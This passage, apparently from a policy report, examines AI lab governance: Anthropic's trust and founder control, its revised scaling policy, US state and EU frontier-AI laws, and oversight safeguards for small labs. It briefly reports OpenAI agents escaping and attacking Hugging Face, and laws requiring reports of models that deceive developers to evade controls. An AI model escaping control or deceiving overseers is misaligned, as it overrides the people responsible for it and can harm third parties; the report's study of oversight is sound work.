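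This gives staff a formal version of the power that OpenAI's employees used in 2023. If the trust's directors removed Amodei over a dangerous release, and the founders and employees thought he was right, they might be able to overrule the trust without anyone threatening to leave for Microsoft. The founders couldn't do this by themselves, so the employees would hold the deciding vote. The trust would have to persuade the people who build the models, which could be difficult if it had to keep the evidence confidential.

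Giving employees this role has some advantages over leaving it with investors. They are more likely to understand the model, and many joined because they cared about safety. But they work for the founders every day and hear the founders' side first.

### What happens as the founders leave?

A founder can lose their place in Founder LLC by leaving the company, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. The remaining members keep the full 50.1%, so each of their votes counts for more. With three members left, any two could direct the Class F share. When two or fewer founders or successors remain, a transition begins that eventually ends the share's power.

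The employees' Class E shares expire at the same time. The founders and employees could then no longer overrule the trust, which would still elect most of the directors. According to KSL, the board would also split into three groups with three-year terms, so shareholders would need more than one year to replace all the directors they elect.

Anthropic has therefore written down a handover trigger, an event fixed in advance at which power passes from the founders to someone independent. This is better than hoping the founders will volunteer to give up control. But the trigger depends on who is still at the company, not on what its models can do. All seven founders were still there in 2026, and thezvi expects them to remain in control until well after Anthropic expects AI to transform the world. So the handover may come after the most important decisions.

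### The safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official and former chief financial officer of Microsoft. KSL's report on the prospectus names the members but doesn't describe the committee's work. The scaling policy doesn't mention the committee and assigns approvals to the full board and the trust.

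So there is no public evidence that the committee can delay a release, which OpenAI's safety committee has done. It may still help by questioning executives and preparing the board's decisions. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he knows what it is like to wait for a regulator to accept the evidence before selling a product. But neither he nor Liddell is an AI researcher, so they would need expert staff to check what the company tells them.

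The founders also have some influence over who joins the board. Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules because one body can elect most of its directors, so it does not need a fully independent nominating committee. It has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The trust still has the final say over its own four seats.

### The dropped pledge to pause

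The biggest known test of this structure came in February 2026, when Anthropic replaced a policy it had described as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The new version removed this commitment. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned many of the stronger ones planned for future models into recommendations for the whole industry.

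Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives three main reasons for the change:

- **Uncertain tests:** The company often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which ruled out a strong case that they were safe but did not show that they were dangerous.
- **Little government action:** Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would persuade governments to act, but American politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth.
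- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach:** A study by the research organisation RAND found that protection against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

A collective action problem lay behind these. If Anthropic paused alone, less careful companies might take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models.

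A pause makes the world safer only if it removes more risk than it adds elsewhere, which depends on how competitors respond. Suppose Anthropic's next model carries a 2% risk of catastrophe and its competitors' models carry 4%, for a total of roughly 6%. If Anthropic pauses, the world is safer if the competitors' risk rises to 5%, but less safe if it rises to 7%. Nobody can measure the added risk well, and a company that profits from carrying on has a reason to overestimate it.

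*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, points out that the old pledge was never as firm as it seemed. From the beginning, a footnote let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second version of the policy also let it do so if a competitor was about to cross one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could have forced an expensive pause.

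They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with an unacceptable level of risk. Breaking an explicit promise would have attracted public attention, whereas rating the danger as high in a Risk Report and defending the release anyway may not. Other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. thezvi is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saying the revision broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

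Williams and Freund ended up more positive than they began. They think it is better for a company to be honest about what it will do than to leave in place a promise it would probably abandon under pressure. They also value the Risk Reports, which cover some models that the company uses only internally. This is a good defence of the new policy's honesty, but it doesn't explain why the company should be able to release itself from the old promise without independent consent.

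Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei, led the work on the new version. Anthropic announced the change without mentioning a board vote or the trust's advice, so outsiders can't tell whether the trustees supported it, objected to it or had little influence. If the company followed this process, the trust could not have blocked the change directly.

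The revision also took effect seven weeks before Anthropic said that the trust's appointees had become a majority of the board. Any founder-led company that phases in oversight has such a period before the handover is complete, and can use it to loosen its rules. There is no evidence that Anthropic chose the date for this reason, and the new board might have approved the same text. But a company that wants credit for phasing in oversight could agree not to weaken its main commitments until the new overseers can vote on the changes.

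The trust is better placed to resist another revision. It can replace four directors, a majority of the board, so the board would be taking a risk if it ignored the trust's advice. But the scaling policy gives the trust only a right to be consulted, and the board could vote to remove the clause that lets the trust veto arguments based on competitors' risks. Writing that veto into the company's charter would make it harder to remove.

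### Is it a model for other young companies?

Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Frazier says this could either preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. The founders' influence should fade, because the original plan was for trustees to elect their successors. Of the first five trustees, only Shah appears in Kingston's 2026 count. But the first trustees may have chosen successors much like themselves, and founders who work closely with a trust can influence it without a vote.

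The founders have also kept more control than the trust's board majority suggests. The listing protected them from investors by guaranteeing them 50.1% of general votes, however many new shares the company sells. A founder still decides on ordinary releases and another founder gives the second signature, so daily control over safety has hardly changed.

This may work well if the founders remain careful. Anthropic has restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, and says it chose not to develop image and video generators to save computing power for research and safety. But founders can make cautious decisions like these without independent oversight. The trust is not publicly known to have blocked a release or removed a director, so its most important powers remain untested.

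Other companies can learn more from the order of Anthropic's changes than from its share classes. Anthropic wrote down its rules, created an independent body and gave it board seats before a crisis forced it to. It also raised enormous sums while doing so, and held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments by June 2026. This weakens the claim that investors won't fund a company with independent overseers, though a less famous start-up might have to offer its investors more.

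The main fault in the sequence is that the trust could choose directors before it had power over any safety decision. Board seats are valuable, but a company needs years to hand over a majority of them safely. Much earlier than that, founders can let an outsider delay a release, approve a reviewer or refuse a weaker safety threshold, and keep control of everything else while they learn whether the arrangement works.

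## What do laws and industry agreements require of a small AI developer?

No law required Anthropic's founders to create a trust, and none would require the founders of a forty-person lab to share control of safety. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, but the heaviest duties apply only to companies with large revenues. The European Union requires more of small developers that offer a model there. Company law and industry agreements add further obligations, but outsiders can rarely enforce them.

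### Computing power, revenue and release

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, set the pattern for the American laws. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations). A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training one. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same two thresholds. Both take effect in January 2027.

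| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All frontier developers | From the start of training |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | From the start of training |
| Publish basic facts about a model | All frontier developers | At release |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | Large ones only | At release |
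| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large ones only | With or without a product |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large ones only | Usually every three months |

The revenue test doesn't count money from investors. SSI has reportedly raised $8 billion, 16 times the threshold, but it would be a small developer if it sold nothing. The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a lab that earned nothing in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would stay small until the end of 2027. But a founder's other businesses can make a new lab large from its first day, because the test includes revenue from affiliates, and companies under common control count as affiliates.

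A small developer must publish basic facts about a model, including its release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions on its use. It could comply without saying whether the model is dangerous. If it never offers the model to outsiders, it doesn't have to publish any of these facts.

Developers must report critical safety incidents, but few accidents would count as one. The laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers must report harm from such a risk, and deaths or injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is not known to have hurt anyone physically, so it would probably count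 only if the agents' behaviour met this test for deception. A small lab that had a similar accident might reasonably conclude that it didn't have to tell the state.

The main penalty clauses in all three laws name only large developers. Fines can reach $1 million per violation in California, and $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. A small lab that hid a serious incident would break the law but would not face these fines. Prosecutors might try a more general law, such as California's ban on unlawful business practices.

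New York's rules could become stricter. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's Department of Financial Services has broad authority to make rules and enforce the act. The act lets the department consider further reporting requirements.

### A forty-person lab with two models

Suppose a lab with forty staff and no revenue trains Model A with 2 × 10²⁵ operations and Model B with 2 × 10²⁶, then offers both to customers in all four places.

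| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| California | No duties under SB 53 | Basic facts at release, incident reports within 15 days, no misleading statements, whistleblower protection |
| New York | No duties under the RAISE Act | Basic facts at release, incident reports within 72 hours, no misleading statements |
| Illinois | No duties under SB 315 | Basic facts at release, incident reports within 72 hours, no misleading statements, whistleblower protection |
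| European Union | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | The same |

For Model B, all three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. None requires the lab to assess the model's dangers, name someone responsible for safety or let an outsider examine the release decision.

Later training also counts toward the American threshold, so the lab could cross it by training Model A further. Another 9 × 10²⁵ operations would bring the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶ and make Model A a frontier model.

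The threshold for systemic risk in the EU's AI Act is a tenth as high, at 10²⁵ operations. The lab would have to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model would pass the threshold. Unless it successfully argued that the model was safe despite its size, the lab would have to test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It would also have to meet the requirements for smaller general-purpose models, such as providing technical documentation and a summary of the training data.

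The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lab with no revenue could therefore be fined up to €15 million, more than any of the three American laws allows for a single violation. But the Act mainly covers models placed on the EU market, so a lab could avoid most of it by keeping a model in-house or selling it only outside the EU.

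For small firms, the EU's voluntary Code of Practice relaxes its rules on separate roles. It also lets them ask the EU's AI Office for help finding outside evaluators. Under the Code, developers should generally use such evaluators unless their model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they searched early and found nobody qualified.

A lab with billions in the bank can still count as small under EU rules. The usual definition requires fewer than 250 staff and either turnover of no more than €50 million or a balance sheet of no more than €43 million. A lab with forty staff and no sales meets the staff and turnover limits whatever its balance sheet, so it qualifies unless a larger company owns a big enough stake in it.

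### Can staff report a danger?

A founder can ignore an engineer's warning, so it matters whether the engineer can safely report it to someone else. SB 53 bars frontier developers of any size from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to address the problem.

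If an employee sues and shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can ask for a temporary court order in the meantime, and the court can award her legal fees if she wins. A small lab probably has more reason to fear this duty not to retaliate than any other duty in SB 53, because an employee can enforce it without a state official deciding to act.

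The law protects only employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who handles only billing software would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The general law protects people who report lawbreaking, but a lab that trains a dangerous model below the threshold may not be breaking any law. A safety researcher at a lab with only Model A would also have to rely on the general law.

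Illinois closes this gap. SB 315 gives similar protection to safety staff at frontier developers, and the state's general Whistleblower Act also covers reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety at any employer. The researcher working on Model A would therefore be better protected in Chicago than in San Francisco. New York's final act omits whistleblower protection (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*), but the state's general labour law already protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to the public.

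In California and Illinois, large developers must also give safety staff an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. Officers and directors see these reports every quarter, except any that accuse them. Small developers don't have to do this. In the EU, companies usually need an internal reporting channel once they have 50 workers, though workers at smaller firms are also protected from retaliation. If four of the lab's forty staff worked on safety, the founder could probably guess who had sent an anonymous complaint. Safety staff therefore need someone outside the founder's control to hear their concerns, and the only such recipient the law provides is the government.

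### Who has to hire an auditor?

Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must have one every year. The requirements to have an audit and publish a safety framework start in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A company that becomes large later has 90 days to begin.

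The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the law. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has named senior people to carry out its safety rules and given them enough power. Checking this would be useful at a founder-led lab, but one with revenue below $500 million doesn't need an audit.

Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as in Gujarat's old pollution audits. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. But the law includes none of Gujarat's later reforms, such as assigning auditors at random.

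An earlier version of California's SB 53 would also have required audits, starting in 2030. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that the delay would give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. In September 2026, the state instead passed two laws that regulate the auditors.

SB 813 creates a state designation for expert auditors, called independent verification organisations. A state agency must publish the criteria by January 2028, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). These auditors may charge a market rate, and the agency will consider whether the developer controls them. But no developer has to hire one under the law, and Senator Jerry McNerney's office, which sponsored it, calls the framework voluntary. A small lab might still want an audit, because a court can treat it as relevant, though not decisive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm from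 the model.

AB 1405 is stricter, but its rules apply to auditors rather than developers. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public registry that must open by January 2029. After that, nobody may sell or conduct the audits it covers without registering. Registered auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, and the public can report them for misconduct. The state can remove auditors who break the rules.

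These laws should make it easier for a small lab to find a credible auditor, but only after 2028. SB 813 defines an audit as a check of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon may not count as an audit under that definition. A lab that wants to know whether its model is dangerous will therefore probably still need a separate evaluator.

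### What directors must watch

Many American start-ups are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts require directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor their company. The rule comes from the 1996 *Caremark* case. Directors can be personally liable if they make no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings.

The case of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, shows what the duty means for a company that depends on one product. In 2015, three people died in a listeria outbreak linked to its ice cream. A shareholder sued, and in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. The shareholder alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular discussion of it and no rule that managers must tell directors about serious problems. The court treated food safety as critical to Blue Bell's mission, so the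 board had to monitor it and not leave it entirely to managers.

Model safety could be just as central to an AI lab. A careful board would discuss it at every meeting, require staff to report bad test results to directors, and keep minutes of what the directors did about them. A board that only heard about the founder's achievements, as OceanGate's apparently did, would be in a much weaker position. Delaware courts have also held since 2023 that officers have a duty of oversight within their own areas, so a founder who is both a director and chief executive can be liable in both roles.

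Courts rarely find directors liable under this rule, though, because bad judgement is not enough. Successful claims also usually involve breaking the law rather than mismanaging a risk the law allows. This weakens the duty for a small AI lab, which has few safety laws to obey. A board that ignored a missed incident report for Model B would be easier to sue than one that carelessly released Model A.

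The duty is also owed to the company, so only shareholders can normally sue on its behalf. In a young lab, the shareholders are mostly founders, investors and staff, who may all have wanted the release. Someone harmed by the model would need a different legal claim.

Becoming a public benefit corporation gives the public little more power. Directors must report to shareholders on the company's public purpose at least every two years, and only shareholders can enforce the duty to balance that purpose against profit. In a private company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares. OpenAI is unusual because it grew out of a charity, which let two state attorneys general demand conditions. A founder with 71% of the votes and a willing board could also drop the status. Delaware no longer requires a two-thirds vote to do so.

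### Promises by the largest companies

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers. A company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that hears from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

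On paper, the accord goes beyond what any of the three states requires. Apart from the auditor, state law doesn't require independent oversight even for large developers, and none of the three laws mentions a board committee. But the accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method. None of the neolabs signed it, so small labs haven't made these commitments.

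The accord leaves much to the companies. Musk signed it, and it calls for an independent board committee, but xAI's owner, SpaceX, had planned to use exemptions from the requirement to have an independent board. If SpaceX never creates the committee, nobody can use the accord to force it to.

In September, Dario Amodei also committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators might have noticed OpenAI's escaping agents in June, because they wouldn't have had to wait for a release or a board meeting. But the companies made these pledges publicly and voluntarily, and can presumably withdraw them in the same way.

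State law could make some of these promises enforceable against large developers, which must comply with their published frameworks. If Anthropic's framework gave evaluators a right of access and the company then shut them out, California's attorney general could seek a fine. Anthropic could still remove the clause, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days. A small lab can publish the same clause, but the attorney general couldn't seek a fine if the lab broke it.

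The accord's voluntary rules may become mandatory. The accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. If Congress does this, the effect on small labs may depend on whether it copies the states' revenue threshold.

### Should small developers be exempt?

The main argument for exempting small companies is that compliance costs don't shrink with the company. Suppose a framework, risk reports and an annual audit cost $3 million a year. That would be negligible for a company with revenue of $10 billion, but if the forty-person lab spent $20 million a year on staff, it would equal 15% of that spending. If enough labs gave up, a few large companies would control the technology, and one of them might be worse at safety than the labs that gave up. The California legislature also said it wanted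 to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

This argument is much stronger for Model A than for Model B. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, training Model A would take about 14 million chip-hours and cost $28 million, while Model B would take 139 million and cost $278 million. The $3 million for compliance is 11% of the cost of training Model A but only about 1% for Model B, so a lab that can pay for a frontier training run can usually also pay to have the result checked.

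The opposing view is that the law should depend on what a model can do, because a dangerous model does just as much harm if its developer has no customers. SB 53's findings partly support this view, stating that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

Capability is harder to use as a legal threshold, though. A lab can estimate its computing power before training starts, but it can't know what a model will be able to do until someone tests it. A law that applied only to models known to be dangerous would give a lab a reason not to test its models for danger. A threshold based on computing power avoids this problem but becomes a less accurate measure of capability over time. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, after three years a model as capable as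 one at the American threshold would need only 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, so the EU's law would still cover it but the three state laws would not.

Lawmakers could combine the two. A company of any size that passed a threshold of computing power would have to test its model and let an independent person see the results. It would face heavier duties, such as regular audits, only if the tests revealed dangerous abilities. Small developers of harmless models would pay for one round of testing, and small firms could stay exempt from registration fees and quarterly paperwork.

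California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and specifies that "large frontier developer" should cover "well-resourced frontier developers". A lab with billions of dollars from investors is well resourced in the ordinary sense, even if it has no sales. The department could recommend counting money raised or spent on training as well as revenue, though the legislature would have to change the law.

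## Which safeguards can a small company adopt before it has independent oversight?

A lab with no sales has few legal duties to let outsiders check its safety decisions, so its founders have to arrange the checks themselves. Several useful checks cost little. But founders can usually remove a check they created, so a safeguard is worth much more if somebody else has to agree to its removal.

### Five safeguards and how a founder could defeat them

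The easiest safeguard to adopt is to name a founder as safety owner. That founder becomes responsible for tests that would otherwise be assigned to no one, and the role takes only some of their time. The safeguard fails if the founder decides in their own favour or passes the work to a junior engineer who can't order anyone to stop. A written list of duties that all staff can see discourages quiet delegation, but it doesn't reduce the founder's bias.

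A small company can require a second person to approve each release, which can catch a founder's mistake or a rushed decision. This takes a few hours, plus any delay while the two people argue. Suppose a founder would wrongly approve 20% of dangerous models, and so would a colleague who judged them separately. If both must agree and their mistakes are unrelated, they will approve 4%. But if the colleague follows the founder half the time and judges independently otherwise, they will approve 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 12%, which is three times as many. A founder can defeat this safeguard by choosing a loyal colleague, replacing one who refuses, or calling a release a "preview" that needs no approval. A co-founder is harder to replace but also profits from the release.

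An outside reviewer with direct access to staff and models can catch dangers that everyone inside has missed. The main obstacle is cost. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of audit for companies near the frontier, and very loosely estimates that the lowest costs $300,000 to $600,000 and the next about $1 million or more. At the lowest level, an auditor typically spends a few weeks and relies mostly on what the company says. That is enough to find a dangerous ability that shows up in standard tests, but not an ability that takes skill to draw out, an undisclosed training run, or a gap between the company's documents and its daily practice.

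*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that the fixed costs of an outside review may be too high for smaller companies. It suggests narrowing the review, appointing one employee as the reviewer's contact, and checking for obvious faults before the reviewer arrives. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Small labs have an advantage in interviews, because a reviewer could interview every employee of a fifteen-person lab for an hour each within two days.

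A founder can undermine an independent review by hiding evidence or controlling what the reviewer publishes. Two people told Reuters, in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports in early October 2026. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text. A young lab can avoid this dispute by accepting terms that reviewers already use. SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses biological risks, keeps control of its methods, analysis and public reports, and lets the developer see a report in advance only to identify confidential business information.

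A reporting route that bypasses the founders lets staff raise problems that the founders are ignoring or causing. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, suggest that an outside ethics board could receive these reports. Such a board is more independent than management, and its contract with the company makes it safer than the press for sensitive information. A small lab could pay an outside director or a law firm a modest fee to receive the reports instead.

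Staff may still keep quiet because they fear retaliation or breaching a confidentiality agreement, and an anonymous form does little to hide who filled it in at such a small lab. It would be better for the outsider to interview every employee privately each quarter, so that nobody stands out by asking for a meeting. Thirteen half-hour interviews would take six and a half hours.

A founder can deter employees from reporting concerns to the named outsider by punishing those who do, or by making them expect punishment. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to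 speak. A lab can reduce this fear by stating in every employment contract that a report to the named outsider never breaches confidentiality. It can also require founders to explain any dismissal to the outside director before it takes effect.

An outside director can catch a decision that both founders favour for the same bad reason. The company would have to pay her a fee, and the founders would give up some freedom. Axon, which makes police equipment, paid members of its ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 a meeting, though a company director has legal duties and would probably want more. Two founders can outvote one outsider, so her seat should carry safety powers that don't require a majority. She could see test results when the founders do, delay a release for a fixed period, pay for a reviewer from a budget the founders can't cut, and block any loosening of a capability threshold.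 The founders could still appoint a friend, bury a bad result in a long document or decline to re-elect her.

### Is the reviewer really independent?

Founders can call almost any outsider independent. A better way to judge a reviewer's or director's independence is to ask who appoints them, pays them, gives them information and can dismiss them, and whether the company can ignore their conclusions.

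A bad appointment can ruin the arrangement. Google shut down its AI advisory council a week after announcing it, partly because two of the appointees were controversial. Schuett and colleagues recommend that a special committee choose the first members of an ethics board and that the members choose their successors. If there are too few qualified reviewers for a lottery like Gujarat's, a small lab's founders could list every reviewer they would accept and let the outside director pick one.

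The reviewer's fee should never depend on the findings, and the reviewer should be able to afford to lose the client. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees. A lab paying $300,000 would stay below 10% with any reviewer that earned more than $3 million a year, so small labs may find this test easier to meet than large ones. Other business ties can also threaten independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic funds the evaluation work the consultancy Accenture does for it, and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter against combining the roles of evaluator and business partner.

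Anthropic provides the best current example of giving outside reviewers good information. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced that it had begun giving a team from METR, an outside evaluator, employee-like access. Six METR staff have company hardware and office space, and can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, apart from customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction. METR has also proposed private interviews with staff. A fifteen-person lab has no comparable risk assessment department, but it can let a reviewer read raw test results and choose whom to interview.

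Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, recommend protecting reviewers who report bad news by giving them funding that the company can't take back and fixed terms that it can end early only for misconduct or a similar cause. Both sit on the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, so they have some interest in promoting it as a model. A lab could easily copy the principle by hiring its reviewer for two years and paying the whole fee into a separate account at the start.

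A reviewer can pass all these tests and still be powerless. Axon announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its ethics board, and nine of the eleven members resigned. Meta's Oversight Board has more power, but only its rulings on whether to remove or restore a post are binding. Meta may reject its wider recommendations, though by the board's own count it has adopted about 75% of them in whole or in part. A similar split would suit a young lab. An outsider could have binding power over a few decisions, such as delaying a release, and advise on everything else, with the founders required to respond to that advice in writing.

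### METR's template for labs behind the frontier

A small lab also needs to know when light checks are no longer enough. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy with blanks for a company to fill in. It starts with cheap measures and switches to stricter ones as the company's models improve:

1. **Cheap tests:** The lab runs standard benchmarks of general ability, such as exam questions and programming, and of skills related to biological weapons, hacking and automated AI research. Its models must stay below every threshold, and it must not have specially trained them on chemical or biological data.
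2. **Forecasts:** The lab estimates how much more computing power would take a model over a threshold.
3. **Outside advice:** A named role or team makes sure the tests happen. The lab discusses its scores and forecasts with an outside auditor every three to six months.
4. **The switch:** If a model reaches any threshold, the team tells the chief executive, the auditor and the rest of the company, and the stricter measures begin at once.
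5. **Stricter measures:** The lab tries much harder to get dangerous behaviour out of the model. Before training further, it must write a safety case, an argument that the next round won't create a hazard it is unprepared for, and an outside organisation must approve it. If the lab can't confirm within four weeks that its security is adequate, it halts development.
6. **Accountability:** A specific person is responsible for the stricter tests and safeguards, and an external organisation audits the company's compliance every year.

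In the stricter stage, the lab repeats the full tests at least every six months, and whenever a model has at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested. Effective compute counts better training methods as extra computing power. If a lab's effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would take about seven months to grow fourfold, so the six-month limit would usually come first.

The template's order suits a lab with little money, because the expensive work starts only when a cheap test shows a need for it. But the template leaves two gaps that a founder could exploit. It requires a named person only in the last part, so a lab in the early stage could make a "team" responsible instead of a specific person. The thresholds are also blank, so a founder could fill in numbers that no model would reach. A lab can close both gaps by naming a person on the first day and having the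 auditor agree to the numbers.

The reference scores need replacing because they date from 2024. On one multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols, GPT-4o scored 57.4% and human experts 79%. If a lab based its thresholds on such scores today, almost any useful model would probably exceed them, and the lab might learn to ignore them. Using the latest models' scores would be worse. Under the template, a model well behind the leaders counts as safe, but by September 2026 OpenAI had classed Astra as critical in hacking, so a model some way behind the leaders could still be dangerous. A better reference is the most capable model that outside testers have examined closely and judged to add little risk. The lab also needs harder tests, since a benchmark can't separate models that all score near the top.

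METR itself warns that the stricter measures may be inadequate for labs with the most advanced models, so a lab at that stage will need a more detailed policy.

### How other fields scale oversight

Regulators in aviation, biology and data protection allow small organisations to operate with fewer people, but they are reluctant to let anyone check their own work.

The US Federal Aviation Administration requires airlines to name an accountable executive who has final authority over operations and controls the money and staff. Charter and air-tour operators must do the same by May 2027. The equivalent in a small company is making a founder the safety owner. An operator with one pilot who does all its safety-related work is exempt from rules that assume it has other staff, such as the requirement for a confidential reporting system, but it must still look for hazards and control them. European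 guidance normally treats an operator with up to 20 full-time staff as non-complex. The guidance lets a competent chief executive also manage the company's compliance checks, but the people who audit a task must not be responsible for doing it.

The US National Institutes of Health has long required institutions it funds for genetic engineering research to have a biosafety committee. The committee needs at least five members, including at least two with no other connection to the institution. Nobody may help approve a project they work on or have a direct financial interest in. The ban on financial interests would disqualify nearly everyone in an AI start-up, because most employees own shares or options. Five members would also be a third of a fifteen-person lab, so one or two outsiders are a more realistic start.

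The EU's data protection law comes closest to solving the small lab's problem. Whether a private company must have a data protection officer depends on what it does with personal data, not on how many people it employs. The officer can be a contractor and can have other duties, as long as they don't conflict with the role. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a conflict can arise if the officer also decides why and how the company uses personal data. By the same reasoning, a head of research shouldn't review the safety of models he decided to build. The law also forbids the company to tell the officer how to do the job, or to dismiss or penalise them for doing it. No law gives a small AI lab's reviewer this protection, so the lab would have to write it into the reviewer's contract.

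### A lab with fifteen people

Suppose two founders run a fifteen-person lab, Maya as chief executive and Ben as head of research. They employ nine researchers and engineers, two safety researchers, a security engineer and an operations manager. The founders hold 71% of the votes and two of the three board seats. Ruth, an outside director with no shares, holds the third. The lab spends $26 million a year, of which $6 million goes on staff and $20 million on computing power. The numbers here and in the triggers below are illustrative, and a real lab should choose its own.

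| Job | Does the work | Answers for it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting thresholds | Safety researchers | Maya | Ruth must agree to loosen one |
| Testing models | Safety researchers | Maya | The reviewer sees raw results and can interview anyone |
| Release decision | Maya and Leila, the senior safety researcher | Maya | Ruth can delay it for 30 days |
| Handling incidents | Security engineer, with anyone he needs | Ben | Ruth hears within 24 hours |
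| Hearing staff concerns | Ruth | Ruth | A law firm hears complaints about Ruth |
| Reporting outside | Operations manager | Maya | Ruth and the reviewer receive copies |

Maya is the safety owner because she controls the money and staff but doesn't build the models. Ben knows the models better, but he would be judging his own work. Either founder, or Leila, can stop a training run or release without asking anyone.

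Suppose the lab finishes a model on 1 March. The safety researchers test it for two weeks, and Maya, Ben, Ruth and the outside reviewer all receive the results at the same time. Maya and Leila both sign the release. Ruth then has five working days to object. If she does nothing, the lab releases the model, so a director who is busy or ill can't block it by accident. If she objects, the lab delays the release for up to 30 days while it runs the tests she asks for. Maya can then go ahead, but she must answer Ruth's objections in writing.

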